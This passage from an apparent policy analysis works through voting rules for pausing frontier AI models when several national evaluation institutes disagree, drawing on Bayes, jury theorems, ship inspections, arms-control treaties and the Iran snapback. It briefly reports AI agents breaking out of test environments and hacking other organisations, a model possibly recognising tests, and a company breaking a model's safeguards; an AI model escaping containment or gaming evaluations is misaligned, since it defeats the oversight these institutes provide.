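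The best quota follows from Bayes' rule, the method behind the earlier calculation with one positive and one negative finding. Let π be the probability, before any testing, that the model has crossed the threshold. The prior odds are then π/(1 − π), and the factor by which the findings multiply them is called the likelihood ratio. For *k* positive findings from *n* equal and independent institutes, the likelihood ratio is

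*L* = (*d*/*f*)ᵏ × ((1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A pause has an expected cost of *F*, the cost of a false alarm, times the probability that the model has not crossed. Letting the model go ahead has an expected cost of *M*, the cost of a missed crossing, times the probability that it has. The pause is the cheaper choice when

π/(1 − π) × *L* × *M*/*F* > 1

In the example, each positive finding multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and each negative finding multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Two positive and three negative findings, as in the hypothetical cyber case, give a combined likelihood ratio of 0.70. If the prior probability is 10%, testing changes the odds from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 12.8. The model has probably not crossed the threshold, but a pause is still worthwhile if a missed crossing is more than 12.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

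The table leads to the same number. Lowering the quota from three to two prevents 5.1 missed crossings per 1,000 models and adds 65.6 false alarms, or 12.8 for each crossing caught. Lowering it from two to one prevents only 0.64 more missed crossings and adds 295 false alarms, or 461 for each crossing caught.

With a 10% prior probability of a crossing, the best quota for pausing is three of five institutes if a missed crossing is between 0.36 and 12.8 times as bad as a false alarm. The best quota is two of five if that ratio is between 12.8 and 461, and one of five if it is between 461 and about 16,600. Above that, it would be better to pause every model, even one that all five institutes had passed.

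Under the invented costs above, the best quota for the cyber threshold, which has a cost ratio of 0.2, is four positive findings out of five. For the biological threshold, it is three at a ratio of 10 and two at a ratio of 100. A single quota for every kind of danger is therefore hard to defend. None of the four rules corresponds to two out of five, the best quota over a wide range of plausible ratios.

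A developer loses much less from a three-day pause than from a thirty-day one, so evidence too weak to justify a long pause can still justify a short first one. This is the main argument for two-stage procedures.

### The jury theorem and unequal institutes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical argument for majority voting on questions with two possible answers. If every member of a group is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority's probability of being right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each member is right 80% of the time, a majority is right 89.6% of the time with three members, 94.2% with five and 96.7% with seven.

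For dangerous models, the assumption about competence requires each institute to detect more than half of all crossings. Weak elicitation can easily leave an institute below that level, even if it is right about most models because most are harmless. If each of the five institutes detects only 40% of crossings, a majority detects 31.7%, which is worse than one institute alone. A rule that needs only one of the five to report a crossing still detects 92%. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a similar problem with very specific claims, which voters often fail to recognise as true. "This model can complete a whole attack without help" is that specific.

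Condorcet's theorem also treats both errors as equally bad and all members as equally able. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, dropped both assumptions. They imagined a decision maker who consults *n* experts, each right with probability *pᵢ*. If *xᵢ* is +1 when expert *i* favours a pause and −1 otherwise, the best rule is to pause when

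Σ *xᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)) + ln(π/(1 − π)) + ln(*M*/*F*) > 0

This is the earlier condition written in logarithms, with a separate weight for each expert. An expert who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets 0.

Their proof assumes that an expert is equally reliable whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. Institutes aren't, because they are more likely to miss a real crossing than to report a false one. A simple alternative is to give each finding its own weight: ln(*d*/*f*) for a positive one and ln((1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*)) for a negative one. At the illustrative rates these are +2.08 and −1.50, so a positive finding counts for about 1.4 negative ones. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) later derived a more general rule in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*.

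When institutes differ in accuracy, the decision can depend on which of them report positive findings as well as how many do. Suppose one institute has a detection rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the other four have rates of 0.6 and 0.2, and two of the five report positive findings. If both belong to the weaker group, the likelihood ratio is 0.12, and with a 10% prior a pause is worthwhile only if a missed crossing is at least 76 times as bad as a false alarm. If one of the two is the strong institute, the likelihood ratio is 7.1, about 60 times higher, and a pause is worthwhile if a missed crossing is at least 1.3 times as bad.

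Nitzan and Paroush also worked out when a single expert should decide alone, as happens under the lead-authority rule. When the prior and the relative harm of the two errors cancel out (for instance, when a crossing has a 10% prior probability and missing it is 9 times as bad as a false alarm), the best expert's weight must exceed the combined weight of all the others. An expert who is right 95% of the time should overrule four who are right 60% of the time, since 2.94 is more than 1.62. If the four are right 70% of the time, their combined weight is 3.39 and they should be able to outvote the best expert. The home country's institute would have to be far more accurate than every other institute to justify giving it the final decision on accuracy alone.

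Exact weights require exact error rates, which are rarely known. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem (2021)* warns that the optimal weights can be problematic in real life and proposes positive weights with a floor and a ceiling. An international agreement could similarly count a finding twice if the institute behind it has passed a common test of its methods, and once otherwise. Governments would resist even that, because few would sign a text that ranks their own institute below another country's. It may be easier to require every institute whose finding counts to meet a minimum standard.

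### When the institutes make the same mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the institutes err independently, which is the least realistic assumption. Institutes that have no contact can still make the same errors, because their errors have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence and shared methods among such causes. National institutes share a lot of both, since they run many of the same public benchmarks, follow the same guidance from their network and receive their test versions from the same developer. If the model has learned to recognise a popular test, all five institutes may get misleading results at once.

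In a simple model of the damage, all five institutes return the same verdict half the time, and that verdict is as reliable as one institute's. The other half of the time, they err independently, as before.

| Positive findings needed | Independent errors: detected / false alarms | Half shared: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% / 41.0% | 90.0% / 25.5% |
| Two of five | 99.3% / 8.1% | 89.7% / 9.1% |
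| Three of five | 94.2% / 0.9% | 87.1% / 5.4% |
| All five | 32.8% / 0.001% | 56.4% / 5.0% |

If half of the evaluators' errors are shared, the rules perform more alike, and those with lower quotas lose most of their protection against missed crossings. A rule that pauses the model when any one of five evaluators reports a crossing misses one crossing in ten, compared with about one in 3,000 when errors are independent. Five negative findings are also much less reassuring. With a 10% prior, they leave a 1.5% probability of a crossing, compared with 0.006% when errors are independent.

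This weakens the case for the strictest-finding rule when missed crossings are much worse than false alarms, which is when the case should be strongest. In the model with shared errors, if a missed crossing is more than about 79 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to pause everything until better tests exist. Pausing when any one of the five institutes reports a crossing is never the best policy, whatever the ratio. That rule adds alarms in the half of cases where the institutes disagree, but it doesn't help in the half where all five miss a crossing together.

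The correlation between real institutes' errors is unknown, but it has been measured for AI models that act as judges. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that accepted or rejected items in fact-checking, mathematics, code review and a test of common misconceptions. Between open models from different families, the correlation of the underlying errors was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical. By their formula, if judges with that correlation were each right 80% of the time, a majority vote among infinitely many of them would still be wrong about 14% of the time. Asking the same model again barely helped. The study tested AI models rather than government scientists, though several institutes do use AI models to grade their tests.

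Li and Hai then used held-out items to test several ways of choosing the quota. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.3 on their scale. A quota matched to the losses from the two kinds of error, but computed as if the judges were independent, reduced this to 52.5. Allowing for correlations between judges reduced it to 50.8. Over four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from matching the quota to the losses. An agreement between governments could reasonably start with those losses too and treat the correlations as a refinement.

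This is in some tension with the checks that make findings comparable. Institutes that use the same tasks, tools and prompts produce scores that are easy to compare, but they also share blind spots. The solution is to standardise only the threshold, the model version and the records, and to let each institute build its own tasks and do its own elicitation. A joint assessment, such as the one the British and American institutes made of Kimi K3, should count as one finding.

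### The objection that nobody knows the inputs

All these results depend on a prior, two error rates and a cost ratio, and critics can fairly say that nobody knows any of them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts, and participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking and that the limits of model evaluations complicate capability thresholds. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 specialists and found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. They add that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate them, and that most current models assume, with little justification, that their parameters are independent.

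The objection is correct about the inputs, but any choice of rule still depends on assumptions about them. People who adopt the strictest-finding rule act as if missed crossings were extremely harmful, the tests very weak, or crossings common, while people who prefer a majority act as if none of this were true. The formula only makes these assumptions explicit so that people can argue about them.

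The table below shows the range of cost ratios in which each quota is best, and how that range shifts when the inputs change. Each row after the first changes one input and keeps the others fixed. Errors are independent in every row.

| Inputs | Three of five is best | Two of five is best | One of five is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.36 to 12.8 | 12.8 to 461 | above 461 |
| Prior of 1% | 3.9 to 141 | 141 to 5,070 | above 5,070 |
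| Prior of 50% | 0.04 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 51 | above 51 |
| Detection rate of 0.4 | 0.32 to 1.9 | 1.9 to 11.4 | above 11.4 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.3 | 5.8 to 54 | 54 to 507 | above 507 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.01 | below 0.17 | 0.17 to 68 | above 68 |

The boundaries move too much for anyone to defend a quota by treating 12.8 or 461 as constants. Weak tests move them most. If the institutes detect only 40% of crossings and half of all models tested have crossed, the one-of-five rule is already best at a cost ratio of 1.3. The best argument for acting on a single positive finding may therefore be that institutes miss so many crossings, rather than that the stakes are so high. A low false-alarm rate also strengthens that argument, which is why a credibility test is valuable.

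Other conclusions hold in every row. Requiring all five institutes to agree is best only if a missed crossing does less harm than a false alarm. If the institutes are equally good, at least one quota misses fewer crossings and raises fewer false alarms than a single authority. In the example with shared errors, requiring three of five to agree detects 87.1% of crossings with a 5.4% false alarm rate, compared with 80% and 10% for a single authority. As the harm from a missed crossing grows relative to the harm from a false alarm, the best quota stays the same or falls.

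For someone who has only a vague idea of the cost ratio, it is more useful to ask how badly each quota can go wrong. Li and Hai suggest looking for quotas that remain optimal over the whole plausible range. Where no quota does, the next best thing is one that is never far from optimal. With the original inputs, the expected cost per 1,000 models, counted in false alarms, is as follows:

| A missed crossing costs | One of five | Two of five | Three of five | Single authority |
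|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as a false alarm | 369 | 74 | 13 | 110 |
| 10 times as much | 369 | 80 | 66 | 290 |
| 100 times as much | 372 | 141 | 587 | 2,090 |
| 1,000 times as much | 401 | 745 | 5,800 | 20,090 |

If the true ratio is between 10 and 1,000, the loss from a two-of-five quota is always less than twice the loss from the best quota. The loss from one of five can be 5.6 times that of the best quota, and the loss from three of five more than 14 times. Shared errors change the total loss far more than the choice between these quotas does. At a ratio of 100, the loss from two of five rises from 141 to 1,115 when half the errors are shared, compared with 1,231 for one of five and 1,339 for three of five. Governments that have agreed on a tolerable quota would therefore gain more from making their institutes' tests different than from arguing further about the quota.

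The calculations also assume that every institute reports what it believes. A government can have its institute misreport to get a foreign rival's model paused, which raises the rate of false alarms, or to get a domestic model released, which raises the rate of missed crossings.

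## The strictest finding prevails

Under the strictest-finding rule, the most severe finding becomes final once every institute has reported. A written version of the rule needs to name the kind of pause and set a reporting deadline. Without a deadline, an institute could hold up a release by never reporting.

Findings can have more than two grades. If four institutes place a model at OpenAI's "High" threshold and one places it at "Critical", the developer must treat it as Critical and add safeguards during development too.

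### Each government controls its own market

Governments get part of this rule's effect without an agreement. Suppose each of five governments closes its market when its own institute reports a positive finding. A developer can then sell its model in all five markets only if all five findings are negative. In the running example, two findings are positive and three are negative, so two markets close, while the home market and two others stay open. An agreement to follow the strictest finding would have stopped the release in all five.

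The EU is the clearest current case. The Commission's new powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever its headquarters, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. *Article 93* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, lets the Commission request mitigation where its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU. A restriction, withdrawal or recall needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". The article doesn't mention other countries' findings, so four negative findings from abroad would not by themselves block a European ban. The Commission can back its requests with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It imposes them directly, which avoids the uneven enforcement that Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the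 EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees in European privacy law, where 27 national authorities share the work.

So far the Commission has moved cautiously. Its AI Office prefers to start with talks and uses formal powers if the talks fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Christoph adds that the unit responsible for the riskiest models is small. The first big case concerns AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December 2026 the Commission had only sent requests for information, though formal investigations could open in December or January.

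The same case shows that a power to regulate markets may have little effect before a product is on sale. The Act exempts research, and legal experts questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. A European ban doesn't stop a developer from training or releasing a model elsewhere, so it couldn't keep open weights out of Europe once the developer had published them in another country. Mitigation might have more effect outside Europe, since a developer that retrains a model for the Commission may find it easier to sell the safer version everywhere.

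### Port inspections of ships

Governments have decades of experience with a similar arrangement for ships. The country that registers a ship, its flag State, is responsible for its condition, but any country whose port it visits may inspect it and detain it if it is unsafe. Regional agreements coordinate the inspections. Members of one such agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), which covers Canada and much of Europe, carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, detained ships 688 times (4.18%) and refused ships access to ports 19 times, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives 77 detentions in 8,999 examinations, or 0.85%.

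In the Asia-Pacific region, 35,546 inspections led to 1,255 detentions (3.53%), according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. Inspectors there work from the same list of international conventions, yet some ports detain ships far more often than others:

| Port authority | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | Share of inspections on high-risk ships |
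|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 528 | 45 | 8.52% | 88% |
| China | 9,894 | 689 | 6.96% | 49% |
| Japan | 4,014 | 101 | 2.52% | 42% |
| Viet Nam | 3,076 | 3 | 0.10% | 44% |

Singapore's rate is high partly because it inspects few ships, and mostly risky ones. This selection effect explains much less of the gap between China and Viet Nam. High-risk ships make up a similar share of their inspections, but China's detention rate is about 70 times higher. The risk categories are crude, so the ships may still differ, though hardly by that much. PortEconomics' *Port state control inspections in the EU* describes a study of 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015 that also found significant differences between countries, even after the EU had harmonised its rules. If institutes vary like this, one or two of them would in effect make most decisions under the strictest-finding rule.

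Other port authorities can't free a detained ship. Under EU law the owner can appeal, but the ship stays detained during the appeal. The Paris MoU's *Detention review panel procedure* also provides for a review, in which the secretariat and four uninvolved authorities give an opinion within 30 days, but the port State does not have to follow it. The deadline for requesting a review is 120 days after the ship's release, so the procedure seems meant mainly to correct the record.

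Detaining a ship differs from banning an AI model because a detained ship can't sail to a more lenient port, whereas a model that one government bans can stay on sale in another country. Such a model is more like a substandard ship that passes along a coast without calling at any port. The Paris MoU complains that these ships fall outside its regular inspections and still endanger crews, other vessels and the sea.

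### The unilateralist's curse

Even if all institutes were equally strict, honest mistakes would often let one of them stop a harmless model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse the general problem. In their model, *N* agents each consider an initiative whose true value to everyone is *V*. Each agent sees *V* plus a random error and goes ahead if the result is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the probability that at least one agent goes ahead is

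*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose the initiative is harmful, with a value of −1, and the agents' errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One agent acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With five agents, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 58%. The most optimistic agent determines the outcome for everyone, even though all five want the common good and none is biased.

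The same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when any party can block a joint action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The strictest-finding rule likewise gives each institute a veto over a release. If a release would have a value of +1, each institute alone would block it 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five would block it is 58%.

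Without an agreement, the curse can also lead to dangerous releases. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every nation follows only its own law on an international matter, the nation with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. One permissive government is enough for open weights to reach the whole world. The strictest-finding rule would prevent this, but it would also block too many good releases.

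They suggest three kinds of remedy. The parties can share their data and reasoning before they decide. Each can discount its own judgement by asking what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else disagrees. Or they can keep their opinions but let a law, a chosen decision-maker or a majority vote determine what they do. In the model with five agents, majority voting does almost as well as knowing the initiative's true value.

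Sharing evidence is the obvious first step for institutes, since they need the logs anyway to check whether their findings conflict. Discounting their own findings can also help a great deal. When the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best bar for going ahead rises from 0 for a single agent to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. For blocking, the signs reverse, so each of four institutes should object only if it values the release below −1. The chance that they block a release worth +1 then falls from 50% to 9%, and they still block a release worth −1 about 94% of the time. But if each institute privately decided how much to discount, nobody would know what a positive finding meant, so it would be better to write a demanding standard of proof into the rule. The institutes could also defer to a majority, but then the strictest finding would no longer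 prevail.

One objection Bostrom and colleagues raise to their own proposal is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who acted against the majority. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites their concession about the historical record as evidence against them. Whether the curse applies to a disputed model depends on why one institute disagrees. It applies if that institute has read the same ambiguous logs more pessimistically than the others. But if the institute has a transcript of the model completing an attack that the others never elicited, outvoting it would be a mistake.

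### Why the highest score is usually too high

The same effect appears when institutes report scores. Suppose a model's true ability is 75 points, the threshold is 80, and five institutes measure the ability with unbiased errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations, or 5.8 points, above the true ability. That puts it at 80.8, so the model would typically count as having crossed the threshold even though its true ability is well below it.

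The bias grows with the number of institutes. In the table, errors are independent and normally distributed, and the highest score decides.

| Institutes | Average excess of the highest score, in standard deviations | Chance of pausing a model one standard deviation below the threshold | Chance of missing a model one standard deviation above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
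| 3 | 0.85 | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82.2% | below 0.001% |

A rule could correct for this by subtracting 1.16 standard deviations from the highest of five scores. The result would be right on average but vary about 50% more than the plain average of the five. If the errors are symmetric, there is no good reason to use the highest score.

### When the strictest finding is nearest the truth

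Defenders of the rule can reply that scores tend to be too low, because weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. Let *b* be the average shortfall from weak elicitation and *σ* the standard deviation of the remaining noise. The average score then lies *b* below the truth, while the highest of five scores lies 1.16*σ* − *b* above it, or below it if that difference is negative. The highest score has the smaller bias whenever *b* is more than 0.58*σ*.

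With a standard deviation of 5 points, a shortfall of 2.9 points is enough to make the highest score the better guide. Debugging alone raised Singapore's maths score for Llama 3.1 by more than twice that. Shortfalls of this size are a stronger reason to let the strictest finding prevail than any appeal to caution.

Leaked test questions and cheating inflate scores, though, so the highest score is the most likely to be inflated. An institute whose finding would bind everyone else should therefore let the others read the test transcripts it is based on.

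The other main argument for the rule is that some missed crossings do irreversible harm. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder for actions that people can undo, and a pause is usually one of these. The rule is therefore most attractive for open weights and for models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Even in these cases, high stakes alone don't justify the rule. In the earlier example, one positive finding out of five was the best quota only when the cost ratio was above 461, and it was never the best when half the errors were shared.

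The argument also depends on someone being able to end a mistaken pause. If the finding is final and the institute that issued it never reconsiders, a pause based on a false alarm may last until the model is obsolete.

### Making the rule workable

The rule works better with few members. At the earlier rates (80% detection, 10% false alarms), three independent institutes would together pause 27% of harmless models and miss 0.8% of crossings. If all ten members of the international network took part, they would pause 65% of harmless models and catch less than one additional crossing in every hundred. Governments outside the group would still control their own markets.

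The members also need a common threshold, because otherwise the country with the lowest one sets it for everybody. The port figures suggest that a shared text isn't enough. The Paris MoU trains inspectors from different countries together, and members of the Tokyo MOU completed seven exchanges of inspectors in 2025. Institutes could start with a cheaper exercise in which they all review the same test transcripts and compare which ones they think cross the threshold. If one institute counts half of them as crossings and another counts none, they should find out why before either can bind the other.

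Finally, the developer needs a way to get the model re-tested. Port authorities detain an unsafe ship until it can sail without danger, and Tokyo MOU authorities made 12,607 follow-up inspections in 2025. A dangerous ability is often harder to fix than a ship's broken fire pump, because the developer can't remove it without damaging the model. The rule should therefore specify in advance which safeguards would end the pause, and the re-test should check whether they hold up against determined attackers.

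Unlimited re-testing would undermine the rule. An institute that detects 80% of crossings will pass an unchanged dangerous model 20% of the time, so a developer allowed three independent re-tests has a 49% chance of at least one pass. A developer should have to show that it has changed the model or its safeguards, or that the first test was faulty, before the institute tests again.

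## Any single credible finding triggers a pause

Unlike the strictest-finding rule, the single-finding trigger doesn't wait for every institute to report, and it lets the other institutes lift the pause later.

### Coordinated pausing

For AI, the idea goes back to *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for developers with five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
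2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous ability, and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, they agree with each other to pause under stated conditions. In the third, one auditor tests the models of several developers, who have all agreed to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

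They see antitrust law as a serious obstacle. American and European competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and a pact between leading developers to hold back their products can look like such an agreement, even if the motive is good. A legal duty to pause largely avoids the problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't making a deal with its rivals. Without such a law, each developer could separately promise its own government to pause after a positive finding. That is probably safer than a pact, though lawyers would still ask why the promises matched.

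The third step is the most debatable for a trigger run by governments. It removes the advantage that rivals gain from a pause, but it also lets one mistaken finding stop several companies. If a false alarm costs each of five developers $1 billion, the total is $5 billion. It would be cheaper to pause only the model the institute tested and immediately test the rival models for the same ability.

### What makes a finding credible

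Any institute in the agreement should be able to file a finding if it ran the model itself, but companies should not. In June 2026, the US government acted against Anthropic in response to another company's claim to have broken Mythos's safeguards. Under this rule, that company would have to take its evidence to an institute, which would have to reproduce the result before a pause began.

A credible filing needs at least four things:

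- the exact wording of the threshold, and the results that meet it
- the model version and the state of its safeguards
- complete logs of the successful runs
- a replay, in which a second team repeats the model's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the test environment and gets the same result

Replaying the recorded commands is better than having the model try again. If a model succeeds only one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did on the simulated network, a second team could easily see no success and wrongly dismiss the finding. The team would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. One replay shows whether the attack works, and the logs then show whether the model cheated.

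A finding about a biological threshold may be impossible to reproduce safely, so independent specialists would have to check whether the model's answers are correct and would help a novice.

Even an imperfect credibility test helps a great deal. At the earlier illustrative rates, with independent errors, a test that throws out half of the mistaken findings cuts the share of harmless models that the trigger pauses from 41% to 23%. A test that throws out four in five cuts it to 10%. Suppose the test also wrongly rejects one in ten correct findings. The chance that all five institutes fail to trigger a pause for a model that has crossed rises from 0.03% to 0.17%, which is still tiny. (Shared errors would make both sets of figures worse.)

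Someone other than the filing institute has to apply the test. If the other institutes voted on it, they would probably vote according to their own findings, which would turn the trigger into a majority rule. A small secretariat could instead check the four items within a day or two, without judging whether the model is dangerous overall.

### What stops at once

The scope of the first pause should depend on what the developer can undo. A developer that is about to publish a model's weights should wait, because it can't take them back. A developer in the middle of a training run can save a copy of the model and continue from there later, so a mistaken pause delays the training and leaves computers idle but loses no work.

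Models that already have customers are harder to pause, as the June order showed. The first pause could stop the developer from adding customers and withdraw the disputed ability from users it hasn't vetted, while other existing users keep access. A complete shutdown could wait until a second institute confirms the finding, unless somebody is already using the model to cause serious harm.

### A draft treaty with two vetoes

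*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft treaty language for a power to pause. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

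The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up training. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are legal but monitored, so the draft's pausing rules apply to models well below today's frontier. Its voting rules are still useful because they show how easily a veto can be misplaced.

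Monitored runs follow a two-member version of the strictest-finding rule. A run can't begin until an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, have approved it in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, and no vote can overrule them.

Once a run has started, a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, holds the power to pause it, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft requires no vote and sets no standard of evidence. MIRI's *Summary* is no more exact, stating that the agency can pause a run "if alarmed by its findings".

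The pause has no end date either. It lasts until the agency considers the run safe to continue, or perhaps until the United States or China objects. Those two countries are the first members of an Executive Council, and each member can veto the agency's decisions. On a literal reading, the United States could cancel a pause of an American run on the day the agency orders it. But letting the run resume is also an agency decision, so China could apparently veto that and keep the pause going. The draft needs to exclude at least one of these readings, and preferably both.

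Scher and colleagues are more careful with another emergency power. If waiting would create a security risk, the agency's Director-General can change the FLOP limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the Director-General lowered the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, training runs between the two limits would have to stop for 30 days, and extending the stop would require the consent of both governments. The expiry prevents one official from imposing a permanent ban, but it also allows either government to let the measure lapse by doing nothing.

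The draft gives the Council a similar role in "challenge inspections", which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. These inspections need the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues modelled this clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it.

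### Votes to start or stop an inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The state sends its request to the convention's Executive Council and Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required information and begins preparations. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and its deliberations may not delay the inspectors.

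Stopping the inspection takes the votes of three quarters of all the members, or 31 of 41, so an abstention helps the inspection go ahead. The Council may stop it only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused take no part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, anyone who wants to protect the accused has to find 31 votes among the other 39 members overnight.

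The convention deals with abuse mostly afterwards. The Council reviews whether the accuser misused its right and, if so, considers whether it should pay some of the costs. Nobody knows how well this works, because no state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared retaliation by the accused or preferred quieter ways of asking. An AI trigger could go unused for the same reasons.

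The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) makes an inspection much harder to start. The request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, on a state's own technical intelligence, or on both. The accused state gets 72 hours to explain. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. Approval requires votes in favour from at least 30 of its 51 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

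Once an inspection is approved, the burden shifts to members who want to stop it. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of approval and carry on unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to stop them. To stay beyond 60 days, they need 26 votes in favour. If they recommend ending the inspection after the Council has let it continue, it ends unless 34 members object. This sequence is untested too, because the treaty is not in force, but it is sensible because members have to be convinced at the start and a few doubters can't interrupt the work after that.

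How abstentions are counted would matter even more for AI, because most institutes won't have finished their tests in the first few days. Suppose three of the network's ten members want to pause a model, two oppose a pause and five have no finding yet. Under a version of the test ban rule, a pause would need six votes in favour, so the model would go ahead. Under a version of the chemical weapons rule, blocking a pause would take eight votes against, so the pause would start.

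An inspection only gathers facts, but a pause also costs a company money. A rule that makes inspections easy to start could be reckless if it held up products for months. The difference matters much less for a pause of a week or two, meant to give other institutes time to test the model.

### The Iran snapback

The United Nations agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, but a single government could restore them through a procedure called snapback. Resolution 2231 contains the procedure, and the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) prints the resolution in full.

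Any state in the deal could notify the Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another participant. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the Council didn't adopt one, the old sanctions returned automatically after the thirtieth day.

The clever part is that the Council had to vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief. A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to restore the sanctions, but neither could use a veto to preserve the relief. The United States, Britain and France could each have ended the relief alone by vetoing its continuation.

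Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on 28 August 2025. The evidence listed in Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) included a stock of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit. The resolution to continue the relief failed on 19 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council fails to adopt resolution that would continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). Four members supported it and nine opposed it, so it would have failed even without the veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months lost by the same margin a week later, according to the United Nations' *Security Council fails to adopt resolution extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Most Council members considered the sanctions back in force from 28 September.

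Russia and China couldn't win the vote, so, together with Iran, they called the complaint "null and void". They argued that the three European governments had lost the right to complain by siding with the United States after it left the deal and by keeping some sanctions of their own. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, added that the three governments had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes, according to UN News (2025). In October, Russia and China also argued that, because the complaint had no effect, all the sanctions had ended for good on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire.

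Russia and China also obstructed the committee that oversees the sanctions. The committee adopts its reports by consensus, and Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes how the two countries blocked the one due in March 2026. The Council still voted 11 to 2 to hold a meeting on the committee's work. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that six months later the committee had no chair or panel of experts.

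The snapback therefore did what its designers intended, but governments still disagree about whether the sanctions exist. An AI trigger would face the same tactics. A government whose leading developer has to stop would question whether the institute was entitled to file, whether it had followed the earlier steps and whether the agreement was still in force. The agreement should specify who settles such objections and by when, and the pause should continue in the meantime. It also shouldn't require consensus to appoint the people who run it.

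The snapback also lacked a credibility test, since the complaining state only had to believe there was a violation. The three European governments had strong evidence, but the procedure would have worked just as well with weak evidence. They filed 51 days before their right to do so was due to expire, and without that deadline they might have kept negotiating longer.

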